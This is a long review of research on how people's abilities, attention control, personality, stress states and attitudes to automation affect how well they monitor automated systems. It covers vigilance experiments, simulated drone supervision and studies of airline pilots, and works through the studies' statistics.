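Skill at the particular job could matter more than any general ability. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024), in *Operator selection for human-automation teaming*, first tested how well people could judge by eye whether two aircraft would come into conflict. The same people then supervised software that detected and resolved conflicts. When the software failed, those who had done better on the manual test intervened faster and more accurately. This is some of the most direct evidence that ability affects how well people catch automation failures. But the test used the same judgement as the monitoring task, so it doesn't show that intelligence or memory would have predicted the result. Much of the variation in how people handled failures also remained unexplained.

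### Memory or attention?

These mixed results may partly reflect what working memory tests measure. In Leidheiser's test, people had to remember letters and also keep the sums from capturing their attention. Pak, McLaughlin and Engle (2023) argue in *The Relevance of Attention Control, Not Working Memory, in Human Factors* that the second ability, attention control, better explains how well people perform complex tasks. They recommend measuring it with a set of three-minute tests. If they are right, working memory scores predict monitoring only to the extent that the test also measures attention control.

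A more recent experiment, reported by Textor, Pak and colleagues (2026) in *A New Look at the Relationship Between Individual Differences in Cognitive Abilities*, supports part of this argument. Participants did a targeting task by hand, with automation that supplied information, or with automation that recommended a decision. Automated recommendations made up for weak working memory only when they were reliable. Attention control predicted performance whatever the automation did. It would therefore be more useful to test than working memory in someone who will work with several kinds of machine, though Textor and colleagues caution that their automation was fairly simple and the result may not hold for more flexible systems.

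Mashburn, Burgoyne and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge, attention, and psychomotor ability*, tested larger groups on simulated work in which people had to monitor and complete several tasks at once. Among 474 people tested online, attention control predicted performance even after the researchers accounted for tests of acquired knowledge, and adding the knowledge tests did not improve the prediction. In a second study, of 321 people in a laboratory, a US military entry test and a measure of processing speed each predicted differences in performance that attention control didn't. The studies show that attention control helps people juggle tasks, but they are only indirect evidence that it helps them catch a machine's errors, because neither was about supervising an automated system. Much of the research in favour of attention control also comes from an overlapping group of researchers, some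 of whom promote the tests, and replications by others would make it more convincing.

In studies of automation, the most common measure of attention control is a questionnaire that asks people how well they can focus and shift their attention, rather than testing whether they can. Brady and colleagues count it as a cognitive ability when they pool results from many studies, but it has as much in common with a personality questionnaire as with a test of ability. People who describe themselves as self-disciplined will probably also say that they concentrate well. A correlation between this questionnaire and monitoring could therefore reflect conscientiousness, ability, or how people like to see themselves.

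Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, used the questionnaire to study how much automation people want. They asked 303 students to imagine a detection task with a computer that was right 90% of the time. Students in the bottom quarter for self-rated attention control wanted the computer to do 67.5% of the work on average, and those in the top quarter wanted 61.5%. The difference was statistically significant but small, and comparing only the top and bottom quarters makes the relationship look stronger than it is. Across all the students, it corresponds to a correlation of only about −0.13. The result also concerns how much help people want, not how well they monitor. People who doubt their concentration may be right to want more help, particularly from a computer that is usually correct.

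### What people can do and what they usually do

Even a good test of ability can't show whether able people will choose to look. The operator in Tempe was looking at her phone, so a better working memory would not have helped her. Psychologists who study work distinguish between maximum performance (how well people do when trying their hardest) and typical performance (how well they do on an ordinary day). Ability limits maximum performance, but typical performance also depends on how much of their ability people choose to use, so conscientiousness should affect it.

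Laboratory experiments tend to measure something close to maximum performance. In Leidheiser's simulation, a new trial came up every few seconds, with a time limit and an instruction to answer as quickly as possible, so participants had little opportunity to let their attention wander. If almost everyone is trying hard, people differ less in effort, and most of the remaining differences are in ability. An experiment like this could find that ability predicts monitoring better than conscientiousness does, even if conscientiousness were the better predictor six months into a dull job. The four-hour drone experiment in which participants were distracted almost half the time probably came closer to measuring typical performance.

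Defenders of the ability view can reply that some lapses are involuntary. In *Working Memory Capacity and Sustained Attention*, Unsworth and Robison (2020) ran four experiments in which people waited for a signal and responded to it. They focused on each person's slowest responses, which tend to occur when attention has lapsed. These were slower in people with lower working memory capacity when the wait was long or unpredictable, but not when it was short and always the same. A quick, regular rhythm probably keeps everyone alert, whereas during a long wait people have to keep themselves alert. Monitoring a reliable machine is much more like the long wait. If the finding carries over, tests of ability predict some of the inattention that employers might blame on character.

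*A locus coeruleus-norepinephrine account of individual differences in working memory capacity* (Unsworth and Robison, 2017) proposes a biological reason. The locus coeruleus is a small region in the brainstem that releases norepinephrine, a chemical that helps regulate alertness. Unsworth and Robison suggest that this system is poorly regulated in people with low working memory capacity, and so only weakly activates the brain networks that control attention. If they are right, telling such people to concentrate would help only a little, which would fit Mackworth's finding that exhortation didn't help.

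The reply has limits. Waits in reaction-time tasks usually last seconds, while participants in the drone experiment could go 10 to 30 minutes without having to do anything. Losing focus for a moment while looking at a screen is also different from putting on a television show. And it isn't clear that the lapses reflect only ability. Unsworth and Robison attribute them to differences in "voluntary control of the intensity of attention", which sounds a lot like an ability to make an effort. A self-disciplined person might describe it as making themselves pay attention.

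Scores on ability tests also depend on effort. Leidheiser required participants to get at least 80% or 85% of the sums right, depending on their age, and excluded five people who didn't. He excluded another two because their memory scores were so low that he thought they weren't doing both parts of the test. These precautions were sensible, but some middling scores presumably still reflect middling effort. If conscientious people try harder on such tests, some of the predictive power attributed to ability comes from conscientiousness.

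Results from outside the laboratory would help show whether ability predicts typical performance. In *Attention control measures improve the prediction of performance in navy trainees*, Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues found that attention control accounted for 9.1% of the variance in student air traffic controllers' academic results that the standard military test didn't explain. Among student naval aviators, its contribution was small and not significant. Academic results reflect more than one session's work, so ability evidently predicts more than how well people perform in a brief burst of effort. But trainees know that their instructors are assessing them and that their careers depend on the outcome, so they have much more reason to try than someone on a quiet night shift.

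Ability may also affect how people use a machine, as well as how well they can judge its output. In *When do students seek AI help?* (Pak, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026), 398 undergraduates answered 30 quiz questions with a moderately reliable AI system available. For each question, they could answer alone, consult a chatbot or accept an AI-generated answer. Students with higher fluid intelligence consulted the chatbot more but were less likely to hand the question over entirely. However, students mostly sought help on questions where they felt they knew little, and about half of the variation in choices was within the same student, from one question to the next. Consulting the chatbot also doesn't show that a student checked its output, since they could have believed whatever it said.

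## The view that present state of mind and attitudes to automation matter more

An operator who has slept badly has the same personality as the day before, and much the same intelligence, but may be much worse at monitoring. Psychologists who emphasise states argue that performance depends mainly on how alert, interested or upset people are while they watch, and how they react when the work becomes tedious. Similarly, someone's opinion on whether a machine needs watching may be a better guide to how often they check it than their general tidiness or sense of duty.

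Both arguments rest on the idea that measures closely tied to a task predict performance on it better than broad traits do. A conscientiousness score summarises how someone behaves over years of work, study and home life, and an afternoon spent monitoring a screen is a tiny part of that. Questions about the person's state of mind that afternoon, or their attitude to the automation, ought to predict their monitoring better.

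The advantage of states over traits may partly come from the way researchers run experiments. Nearly all experiments observe each person once, and performance in a single session depends a lot on luck and passing mood. Suppose conscientiousness correlates at 0.20 with performance in one session, and half of the variation in that performance comes from lasting differences between people. If the other half is unrelated to conscientiousness, the trait's correlation with a person's average over many sessions would be 0.20 / √0.5, or about 0.28. How the person felt on one day would predict that average less well than it predicted that day's performance. States could therefore predict performance better than traits in the laboratory even if traits were better at predicting performance over a year of work.

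### Measuring states and coping

Much of the evidence comes from the Dundee Stress State Questionnaire. The full version, described in *Task Engagement and Attentional Resources* (Matthews, Warm and Smith, 2017), has ten scales of six to eight questions each, which researchers combine into three broader scores. Task engagement combines energy, motivation and concentration, and people who score low feel tired, apathetic and easily distracted. Distress covers tension, low mood and a feeling of not being in control. Worry covers intrusive thoughts about the task or anything else. A bored operator on a quiet night shift may be low in engagement without being distressed.

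A second questionnaire, the Coping Inventory for Task Situations, asks people how they dealt with the demands of the task. Task-focused coping means concentrating on doing it well. Emotion-focused coping means dwelling on one's feelings or blaming oneself, and avoidance means mentally giving up.

Matthews and colleagues favour resource theory to explain why engagement would help people detect things. On this theory, sustained attention draws on a limited supply that a demanding watch gradually uses up, and they treat engagement as a sign of how much of that supply a person has available. But they acknowledge that the engagement score could also reflect effort or strategy. Someone who reports feeling motivated may just be trying harder, in which case engagement looks more like a result of conscientiousness than a rival explanation.

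### States in vigilance experiments

In 2009, Victor Finomore, Gerald Matthews and colleagues reviewed the research on individual differences in vigilance. They concluded that temporary stress states predict performance better than stable traits such as the Big Five. Extraverts did modestly worse in some studies.

In *Individual differences in vigilance* (2010), Shaw, Matthews and colleagues measured personality traits, states of mind, coping and cognitive ability in 210 people, who each performed one of two demanding visual tasks. The traits only weakly predicted how many targets people detected, although extraverts again did worse. Ability, engagement and coping were more strongly related to detection.

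Weldon and Shingledecker (2009), in *Vigilant Warrior™*, give figures for what appears to be the same group. For 12 minutes, students watched pairs of letters made up of D, O and a backward D. Half of the students had to respond whenever the two letters matched, which they could judge by comparing them on the screen. The other half had to respond only to a pair of Os, so they had to remember what they were looking for. These are some of the correlations with the number of targets detected:

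| | Matching letters | Pair of Os |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement before the task | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Engagement after the task | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Distress after the task | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Worry after the task | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Task-focused coping | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Emotion-focused coping | −0.23 | −0.18 |
| Avoidance | −0.43 | −0.30 |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Impulsivity | −0.17 | −0.13 |
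| Cognitive disorganisation | −0.10 | −0.09 |

With 105 people in each column, a correlation has to be about 0.19 or larger to be statistically significant. Engagement after the task and avoidance have the strongest correlations, stronger even than that of fluid intelligence, but distress and worry are not clearly better predictors than the traits. Impulsivity, which here includes acting without thinking first, is roughly the opposite of deliberation, a facet of conscientiousness. Its average correlation across the two tasks is about −0.15, the same as for worry and only slightly weaker than for distress. With 210 people, a correlation of that size would be just significant (p ≈ 0.03), but impulsivity was one of four traits in the analysis, so one of them might have reached that level by chance.

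The coping results also need some care, because people filled in the questionnaire after the task, and someone who admits to having mentally given up is describing something very close to poor performance. The correlation still supports the third premise of the argument for conscientiousness, that people who keep up their effort catch more, but it doesn't identify who will keep up their effort.

A fairer comparison would measure people's state of mind first and their performance afterwards. *Predicting battlefield vigilance* (Matthews, Warm and colleagues, 2014) came closer to this. It gave 462 people ability tests, a short vigilance task and stress questionnaires, and then a 60-minute battlefield-monitoring simulation. In Weldon and Shingledecker's account of what appears to be the same experiment, participants watched columns of military vehicles move across a map. The tank at the front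 of one column had two gun barrels, which appeared for a twentieth of a second at a time. Depending on the version, participants had to report when the barrels differed in length or when both were longer than usual. Some also received cues about upcoming targets or had to answer spoken questions about where vehicles were.

The whole set of tests predicted between 24% and 44% of the variance in performance, depending on the version. That is impressive for vigilance, where standard psychological tests usually predict less than 10%. But engagement contributed little of it. Weldon and Shingledecker added the predictors one group at a time:

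| Share of variance added | Barrels of different lengths (110 people) | Both barrels longer (352 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ability tests | 8.6% | 15.0% |
| Short vigilance task | 19.8% | 12.0% |
| Engagement after the short task | 4.3% | 1.1% |

Engagement was entered last in the analysis, so any predictive power it shared with the short task was attributed to the short task. Even so, performance on a few minutes of similar work was often the best predictor of performance over an hour of monitoring. This fits the idea that close predictors work better than distant ones, but the closest predictor here was a sample of performance rather than a feeling. Personality scores were unrelated to performance. Weldon worked for a company involved in developing the tests, so replications by people with no stake in them would be useful.

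Much of the evidence in favour of states comes from Matthews, Warm and their collaborators, and other teams have had mixed results. *The abbreviated vigilance task and its attentional contributors* also reports a relationship between engagement and performance, but the factors that predicted performance in a first watch differed from those that predicted it in a second watch shortly afterwards. In *The Effects Of Individual Differences On Vigilance Training And Performance*, Teo, Schmidt and colleagues (2014) found that individual differences generally affected neither how well people performed nor how much they gained from training.

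### Does feeling engaged come before doing well?

People who know they are missing targets may lose interest or become upset. If so, a questionnaire given at the end of the session partly measures how well they performed. This may have happened in the letter-pair experiment. In the version with pairs of Os, engagement measured before the task correlated with detection at only 0.12, compared with 0.40 for engagement measured afterward.

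Matthews and colleagues' 2017 paper makes measuring engagement after the task look like less of a problem. In its first experiment, 220 students tried to spot when flickering lines on a screen became longer. Their engagement before the task correlated at 0.22 with their hit rate on each of two versions of it. Their engagement afterwards correlated at 0.19 and 0.22, so measuring it afterwards did not inflate the correlation. In the second experiment, the correlations were also nearly the same on the first day of testing (0.20 before the task and 0.19 after), but on the second day the correlation was higher for engagement measured after the task (0.31) than before it (0.20).

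Some of the relationship between engagement and performance is therefore present before anyone has had a chance to do badly, but a correlation of about 0.2 isn't large. Conscientiousness correlated at −0.25 with misses among airport screeners and at 0.23 with sensitivity in Rose and colleagues' short vigilance task. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but engagement reported in advance doesn't clearly predict performance better than conscientiousness does.

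The second experiment also shows most clearly how a state can change while a trait stays the same. The researchers tested 204 healthy people, then tested them again several months later, when 96 had a cold. Participants had to press a key whenever an O flashed among Ds and backward Ds. Those with colds reported much lower engagement than the healthy group even before the task began, and caught fewer targets. The two groups had been about equally engaged on the earlier visit, so the illness is a more likely explanation than any lasting difference in character.

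The researchers compared several statistical models of the results, and one in which colds reduced detection only by reducing engagement fitted about as well as one that added a direct effect of the illness. But the model used engagement ratings taken after the task, and a cold could lower both engagement and detection without one causing the other. The experiment does show that a person's ability to monitor can change a good deal while their personality score stays the same, so an employer who knew only the score would miss the change.

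### Two hours supervising simulated drones

Wohleber's experiment compared traits and states in 131 psychology students at the University of Central Florida as they supervised automation. The students rated how well 40 adjectives described them, filled in a 21-item version of the Dundee state questionnaire, trained for about an hour, and then supervised four simulated aircraft for two hours. Afterwards they filled in the state questionnaire again, about the last ten minutes of the session.

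The aircraft flew themselves and sent back images, which participants opened from a queue. In one task, participants had to count the green diamonds among other green shapes, and the software highlighted a suggested answer. In the other, the software marked tanks it had identified as hostile, and participants had to decide whether to authorise a strike. This was harder, because friendly and enemy tanks differed only slightly in size and barrel length. Participants could accept the software's recommendation or choose another answer, and an image disappeared if they hadn't dealt with it within 20 or 30 seconds. Each type of image came up 60 times in two hours, alongside small jobs such as answering messages.

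The software's recommendations were right 60% of the time for 64 participants and 86.7% of the time for the other 67. Wohleber and colleagues recorded accuracy, reliance and neglect (how often participants let an image expire without opening it).

The session was boring enough to be a reasonable test, since engagement fell by 1.31 standard deviations while distress hardly changed. Among participants with the less reliable software, accuracy on the tanks held up for about 45 minutes, fell over the next hour and then recovered sharply in the last 15 minutes. Participants could see on the map that the aircraft were nearing the end of their routes, which may have prompted them to try harder. If so, some of the earlier decline happened because they were unwilling, rather than unable, to keep up their accuracy, and conscientious people should be less prone to that kind of decline.

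Yet the trait scores did not predict performance. The researchers correlated the Big Five with all three measures on both tasks and found no more significant results than chance would produce. Five traits and six outcomes make 30 correlations, so one or two would be expected to be significant even if no trait had an effect. The traits also did not predict performance better at one level of reliability than at the other.

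Conscientiousness did predict how people felt. More conscientious participants reported less distress at the end of the session (r = −0.35) and less worry (r = −0.22), but they were no more engaged than anyone else. People high in neuroticism reported more distress (r = 0.29) and more worry (r = 0.33), and extraverts were less engaged (r = −0.19).

The states were better predictors of what people did in the second hour. After allowing for gender, experience with shooting games and the reliability of the software, the three states together explained another 12% of the variance in accuracy at counting diamonds. They explained 10% of the variance in neglect of the tank images and 11% for the diamond images. Less worried people counted more accurately, and more engaged people neglected fewer diamond images.

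Distressed people tended to be less accurate on the tanks when the software was often wrong, but more accurate when it was usually right. Perhaps some anxiety makes people try harder at an easy task and disrupts a difficult one. The researchers also write in the text that distressed people neglected more images of both kinds, but their table gives distress a negative weight, which would mean that distressed people neglected fewer. The text is more likely to be correct, since it fits what the researchers report from other experiments.

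None of the states predicted reliance. Participants' willingness to accept the software's answers depended mainly on how often it was right. This exception is important because overreliance is much of what people worry about when someone supervises a machine.

Wohleber and colleagues concluded that their findings "do not support selecting operators on the basis of personality". They suggested checking operators for stress and fatigue instead, perhaps with automation that adapts when an operator is struggling, but noted that researchers still need a valid way to detect stress from physiological signals.

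### Could the experiment have missed an effect of conscientiousness?

The experiment shows that conscientiousness had no large, consistent effect on performance, but it can't rule out a modest one. Each trait score came from only about eight adjectives, which makes it imprecise and leaves no way to separate self-discipline from tidiness. Measures of performance are imprecise too. If the questionnaire had a reliability of 0.8 and the performance measure 0.7, where 1 means no random error, an underlying correlation of 0.25 would appear as 0.25 × √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.19.

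A standard approximation gives the number of people needed to detect a correlation with 80% power, meaning that four out of five such studies would find a significant result:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The 1.96 comes from the usual significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power target. For r = 0.19, z is 0.192 and the required sample is about 215 people, compared with the 131 in Wohleber's study.

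| True correlation | People needed for 80% power | Chance of a significant result with 131 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 783 | 20% |
| 0.19 | 215 | 59% |
| 0.25 | 123 | 82% |

An experiment of this size would miss a correlation of 0.19 about two times in five. But the researchers looked at six outcomes, and if conscientiousness had correlated at 0.19 with all of them, three or four of those correlations should have been significant on average. Chance alone would produce only one or two significant results across all five traits. The results are therefore evidence against a modest effect on every outcome, but they don't rule out a modest effect on one or two outcomes, such as neglect, or a very small effect on all six.

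The comparison between traits and states was also somewhat uneven. The analysis of states covered only the second hour, when participants were most likely to be tired, but the researchers don't mention restricting the trait correlations this way. If conscientiousness helps mainly after other people's effort has faded, including the first hour would make its effect look smaller. The analysis also used states measured at the end of the session, although participants had filled in the same questionnaire at the start. By the end, a participant might well have felt distressed because they had watched dozens of images expire.

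Finally, the software made far more mistakes than most systems that people supervise. Out of 60 recommendations on each task, it got about 8 wrong in one group and 24 in the other. Errors were so common that nobody needed much self-discipline to remember the software was fallible. The experiment is good evidence about tired people working with mediocre automation, but weaker evidence about people watching a machine that fails once a month.

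### Attitudes to automation

Mood might explain why someone monitors badly on a particular day, and attitudes might explain why some people habitually leave machines unchecked. Researchers call this habitual tendency complacency potential. The first scale for it, the Complacency Potential Rating Scale, asks people whether they agree, for example, that cash machines save time compared with bank tellers. Most of its questions are about confidence in technology rather than monitoring.

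Singh (1993), in *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation*, tested the scale on 24 people who weren't pilots. In a flight simulation, they tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated system checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. Among participants with high complacency scores, those with the highest scores detected fewer failures (r = −0.42). When the automation's reliability stayed constant, energetic people did better at first, which fits the research on engagement. Extraversion was unrelated to monitoring.

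These results are not very informative because the study had only 24 people. A correlation in the whole group would have to exceed 0.40 to be significant, so the study would almost certainly have missed an effect of extraversion of ordinary size. The complacency result applies to only part of the group. If that part was half, or 12 people, the correlation of −0.42 is compatible with a true value anywhere from −0.80 to 0.20.

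Lawrence Prinzel and colleagues tested the same idea for NASA in 2001 with 40 students, who completed two 40-minute sessions of similar tasks. According to Gawron (2019) in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, they used questionnaires to measure complacency potential, boredom proneness and everyday cognitive failures, such as not noticing road signs. Students who scored above the median for complacency potential were worse at monitoring the automation. DeVries (2001) apparently describes the same experiment in *An Examination of Individual Differences in Monitoring for Automation Failures*, and concludes that personality predispositions, meaning scores on these three questionnaires rather than the Big Five traits, influence who becomes complacent.

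The students with high complacency scores also did worse at the manual tracking task, which fits poorly with that conclusion. Parasuraman and Manzey describe complacency as moving attention from the automated task to the manual ones. Students who neglected the automation for that reason should have been better at tracking, or at least no worse. Doing badly at both tasks looks more like a sign of poor concentration, low motivation or a lack of skill at this kind of simulation.

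The three questionnaires also overlapped so much that the experiment can't establish which of them mattered. Complacency potential correlated at 0.60 with boredom proneness and at 0.71 with cognitive failures, and those two correlated at 0.72 with each other. The link between complacency potential and cognitive failures is surprising, since one scale measures faith in machines and the other measures lapses such as failing to notice road signs. Perhaps all three scales were measuring something more general, such as distractibility or a habit of agreeing with questionnaire items. Low conscientiousness could also explain the overlap, since Gorelik and colleagues found that people who get bored easily tend to be less conscientious, but Prinzel's team apparently didn't measure it.

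Boredom proneness and cognitive failures have predicted detection less well in larger groups. Weldon and Shingledecker measured both in 210 students. The cognitive failures questionnaire contributed to the "cognitive disorganisation" factor in the table above, which correlated at about −0.1 with detection. Part of the boredom questionnaire contributed to another factor, which correlated at less than 0.1. Twelve minutes may be too short for boredom proneness to impair detection much, though, so a two-hour watch would be a better test of that questionnaire.

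### Predicting checking, or restating it?

Merritt and colleagues developed their newer scale because many of the original questions concerned confidence in technology, and some mentioned technology that few people still use. They wrote ten new items, gave them to people on an online work platform, and kept answers from 475. The items formed two separate scales. One measures how willing people are to use automation when they are busy, and the other measures how much they think automation needs watching, with items such as "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time."

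Only the second scale correlated substantially with how often people expected to check. Participants imagined being very busy in situations such as riding in a self-driving car or flying a passenger jet on autopilot, and rated how often they would monitor the system. People who thought monitoring was unnecessary said they would do less of it. The simple correlation in the paper's table is −0.38, which accounts for about 14% of the variance. The abstract gives the correlation as −0.42, but that figure comes from a regression that also included the other scales.

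Some correlation is to be expected, because one questionnaire asks whether people think constant monitoring is a waste of time and the other asks whether they would monitor constantly. The same person answers both in one sitting, with no machine to watch and no penalty for claiming to be careful. Merritt and colleagues recognise this and recommend testing the scale against actual behaviour, for example by tracking people's eyes.

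Their results also raise doubts about the earlier experiments, because the original complacency scale doesn't appear to measure attitudes to monitoring. It correlated at only −0.08 with how often people said they would monitor, and at 0.05 with the new monitoring scale. The original scale has some evidence from real behaviour, in groups of 24 and 40, while the new scale measures attitudes to monitoring but was validated against imagined behaviour. Research with either scale has not yet shown that people's attitudes to monitoring predict whether they check.

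The monitoring scale correlated only weakly with a general tendency to trust machines (r = 0.16). Someone can think that machines are usually right and still believe in checking them. This is a sensible combination for a supervisor, and a questionnaire about trust alone would not detect it.

### Conscientiousness acting through states and attitudes

Conscientiousness could affect monitoring through states and attitudes, so the two explanations are compatible. In the causal chain that Brady and colleagues propose, traits act through states, so conscientious people might monitor well because they stay calmer during a dull session or use more task-focused coping. A conscientious person might also regard checking as part of the job. As with the airport screeners' search habits, adjusting for these differences could make conscientiousness look irrelevant even if it caused them.

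Wohleber's data allow a rough estimate of one such route. Conscientiousness correlated at −0.35 with distress, and distress had a weight of about 0.25 in predicting neglect of the tank images, assuming the direction stated in the text is correct. If conscientiousness affected neglect only by reducing distress, the two should correlate at −0.35 × 0.25, or about −0.09. Detecting a correlation that small would take around 1,000 people, so the experiment would have found nothing even if this route were real.

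Conscientiousness might have a larger effect if it also increased engagement, but in this experiment it didn't. Wohleber and colleagues mention that in an earlier, busier version of the simulation, conscientious people were more engaged, but only when the workload was high. This counts against the argument that conscientious people have an advantage in dull jobs such as supervising reliable automation, where there is usually too little to do.

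There is even less evidence about attitudes. Merritt and colleagues didn't measure the Big Five, so their study doesn't show whether conscientious people think machines need more watching. They probably do, but dutiful people also tend to follow instructions, and many employers tell staff to trust the system and get through the queue. A conscientious employee in such a workplace might check less than a careless colleague who enjoys finding the machine's mistakes.

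## The view that the task and the machine decide whether personality matters

Some researchers think that circumstances explain most of the difference between good and bad monitoring. For example, an employer's instructions can change how often staff check the software. The strong version of this view is that nearly everyone monitors reliable automation badly, so it hardly matters who does the job. A more moderate version is that a trait such as conscientiousness helps under some conditions and makes no difference, or even does harm, under others.

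The strong claim, that personality stops mattering, is true only if the job makes people perform alike or the remaining differences between them come from something other than character. Evidence that people monitor badly is not enough, because a tedious job could double everyone's misses and still leave careful people ahead of careless ones. The airport screeners, for example, missed 23% of their targets on average, but the more conscientious among them missed fewer.

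### When nearly everyone misses things

If complacency comes from dividing attention between competing tasks, as Parasuraman and Manzey argue, people in the same situation may well perform alike. A pilot might have to hold a heading by hand while software monitors the engines. The heading will drift within seconds if the pilot neglects it, but the engines will probably be fine. Most people would look mainly at the heading, and a careful pilot has as much reason to do so as a careless one.

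Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. This suggests that inexperience alone doesn't explain complacency, but it isn't evidence about personality, because experts differ from novices in experience and some experts may still be more careful than others. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute complacency to the person, the situation and the machine acting together, which is closer to the moderate claim than the strong one.

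Airline accidents provide evidence about people who monitor for a living. On an airliner, one pilot flies while the other monitors. Airlines introduced this division of labour after a crash in 1972, when the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 were so absorbed in a burned-out light bulb that they didn't notice the aircraft descending into the Florida Everglades. Monitoring still failed before a crash in San Francisco in 2013, when none of the four pilots in the cockpit noticed the airspeed falling on an instrument directly in front of them. One person's character is unlikely to explain a mistake that four people made. But accidents only include cases where nobody noticed in time, so they can't show how often a more careful pilot does notice.

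In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) observed 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a full-motion simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. Each acted as the monitoring pilot for three periods of about 16 minutes and had to make a standard callout as the aircraft descended to each of nine assigned altitudes. About every two minutes, an experimenter sitting behind them asked whether they were thinking about the flight or something else.

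The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25%, and only one pilot made all nine. They missed 18% of callouts when they had nothing else to do, compared with 58% when they were talking or operating equipment. They also reported thinking about something other than the flight 36% of the times the experimenter asked.

Even when pilots reported that they were thinking about the flight, they had just missed 15% of callouts, compared with 23% when they reported that their minds were elsewhere. This difference came entirely from the earlier part of the descent, when altitudes followed one another without a break. Closer to the airport, where there were gaps between altitudes, pilots who reported daydreaming had missed fewer callouts than those who reported thinking about the flight (8% compared with 30%). Casner and Schooler suggest that the daydreaming pilots had waited for the gaps to let their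 minds wander.

The experiment provides little evidence that diligence fails, although the paper's subtitle includes it among the causes of monitoring failures. The main reason to expect it to fail is the vigilance decrement, but these pilots never kept a long, unbroken watch because other jobs interrupted them every few minutes. Their performance did not decline over the 16 minutes. The 15% figure also does not show that pilots missed altitudes while concentrating. The experimenter's question came as late as two minutes after the callout was due, so a pilot could have been daydreaming when the callout was due and thinking about the flight again when asked.

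The spread of scores is better evidence for the strong claim. If all 16 pilots had been equally good, each with a 25% chance of missing any of the nine callouts, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of √(9 × 0.25 × 0.75), or 1.3, in misses per pilot. About one pilot would have made every callout. The actual standard deviation was 1.4, and one pilot did make every callout. The results therefore look much like what luck would produce among 16 equally good pilots.

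However, 16 people with nine callouts each are too few to establish that the pilots were equally good. The standard deviation in a larger group of such pilots could plausibly be from 1.0 to 2.2, and a value near the top of that range would allow for large differences in skill or character. Airlines had also selected and trained everyone in the study, which probably screened out many careless people. Casner and Schooler didn't measure personality, so their results can't show whether conscientious pilots missed fewer callouts.

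The experiment provides good evidence that a person's role affects their attention. The pilots took turns flying and monitoring. At the highest level of automation, the pilot flying had little more to do than the pilot monitoring, because both were mainly watching the automation. Yet pilots' minds wandered on 21% of the occasions when they were flying and 41% when they were monitoring. The same people did both on the same day, so personality can't explain the difference. Casner and Schooler suggest that pilots feel less involved in a flight when someone else is flying.

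UC Santa Barbara, where Schooler works, said the study indicated that people are unlikely to get better at watching computers, no matter how carefully employers select or train them. In the paper, however, Casner and Schooler raise the possibility that keeping daydreams to quiet moments is a skill that employers could select for or teach. They cite earlier work in which people with higher working memory capacity were better at keeping their minds on demanding tasks.

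### Conditions that change the effect of a trait

A trait can affect monitoring only where people have some choice about how to behave and that choice affects the result. Even someone with little self-discipline will keep looking at a system that prompts them every few seconds, and everyone will catch obvious failures. Conscientiousness should matter most somewhere between those extremes, and the moderate claim is that researchers have to find out where.

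Szalma and Taylor were the first to investigate how all of the Big Five relate to people's responses to automation. In *Individual Differences in Response to Automation*, they had 161 students look for threats in a simulation of an unmanned ground vehicle. The students monitored two or four displays, with help from automation that was 75% or 95% reliable. The researchers also varied whether the help was well matched to changes in the task's demands.

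The demands of the task had the largest influence on the results. The reliability of the automation and the timing of its help had no direct effect on how hard people found the work or how stressed they felt, but they affected people differently depending on personality. Most relationships between traits and outcomes changed with at least one feature of the task.

Students high in neuroticism performed worse in some conditions and generally found the work harder and more stressful. Students high in any of the other four traits, including conscientiousness, generally felt less stress and found the workload lighter. But for extraversion and agreeableness, some relationships changed direction between conditions, including those with worry, frustration and mentally giving up on the task. A trait's average effect across all conditions could therefore be close to zero even if it had an effect in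 each of them.

Lin (2017) cites this experiment in *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation* when predicting that conscientious people will do better with reliable automation, because they will be less likely to rely on it too much or ignore its help. But Szalma and Taylor did not find that conscientious students agreed with the automation significantly more or less often than others. So if reliability changed how well conscientious people performed, the reason probably wasn't a simple tendency to accept or reject the automation's advice.

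Results like these need replication. Five traits and three features of the task make 15 possible combinations, and if the tests were independent, chance alone would make at least one significant about 54% of the time. Szalma and Taylor also studied several outcomes (performance, workload, stress and coping), which made a false positive more likely. But Brady and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they pooled results from many studies. The correlations for personality varied in a way that suggested they depended on a feature of the studies, such as the kind of task.

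### Conscientious students under a heavy load

Lin's own experiment used the same kind of drone simulation as Wohleber's quieter experiment, with the same diamonds to count and tanks to identify. The 101 students each worked for one hour, and the software's recommendations were right 80% of the time. Some students had a light load of about 100 other events to deal with during the hour, such as status lights and radio messages, while the rest had a heavy load of about 820.

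The heavy load made everyone's work worse on average. Across the two kinds of image, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 77.1%, and the average number of images that students never opened rose from 3.9 to 8.4 per task. Conscientiousness also had a different relationship with performance under each load:

| Correlation of conscientiousness with | Light load | Heavy load |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement at the end of the session | −0.07 | 0.43 |
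| Reliance on the software, tanks | 0.06 | −0.37 |
| Reliance on the software, diamonds | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Images never opened, tanks | 0.11 | −0.29 |
| Images never opened, diamonds | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| Accuracy, tanks | 0.15 | −0.21 |
| Accuracy, diamonds | −0.23 | −0.16 |

With just under 50 people in each group, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant. None of the correlations under the light load reached that size. Under the heavy load, conscientious students were more engaged, relied less on the software for both kinds of image and left fewer tank images unopened. The correlations differed significantly between the two loads for engagement, and for reliance and unopened images in the tank task.

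A fairly ordinary difference in conscientiousness mattered about as much as an important choice in the software's design, but only when students were busy. In the tank task under the heavy load, students left an average of 12 images unopened. A student one standard deviation above average in conscientiousness would be expected to leave about 2.3 fewer unopened and to rely on the software about three percentage points less often. Lin also varied what the software did when a student didn't respond. For some students it waited for approval, and for others it went ahead with its recommendation unless they chose a different answer in time. The second design raised reliance by about three percentage points and the number of unopened images by about two.

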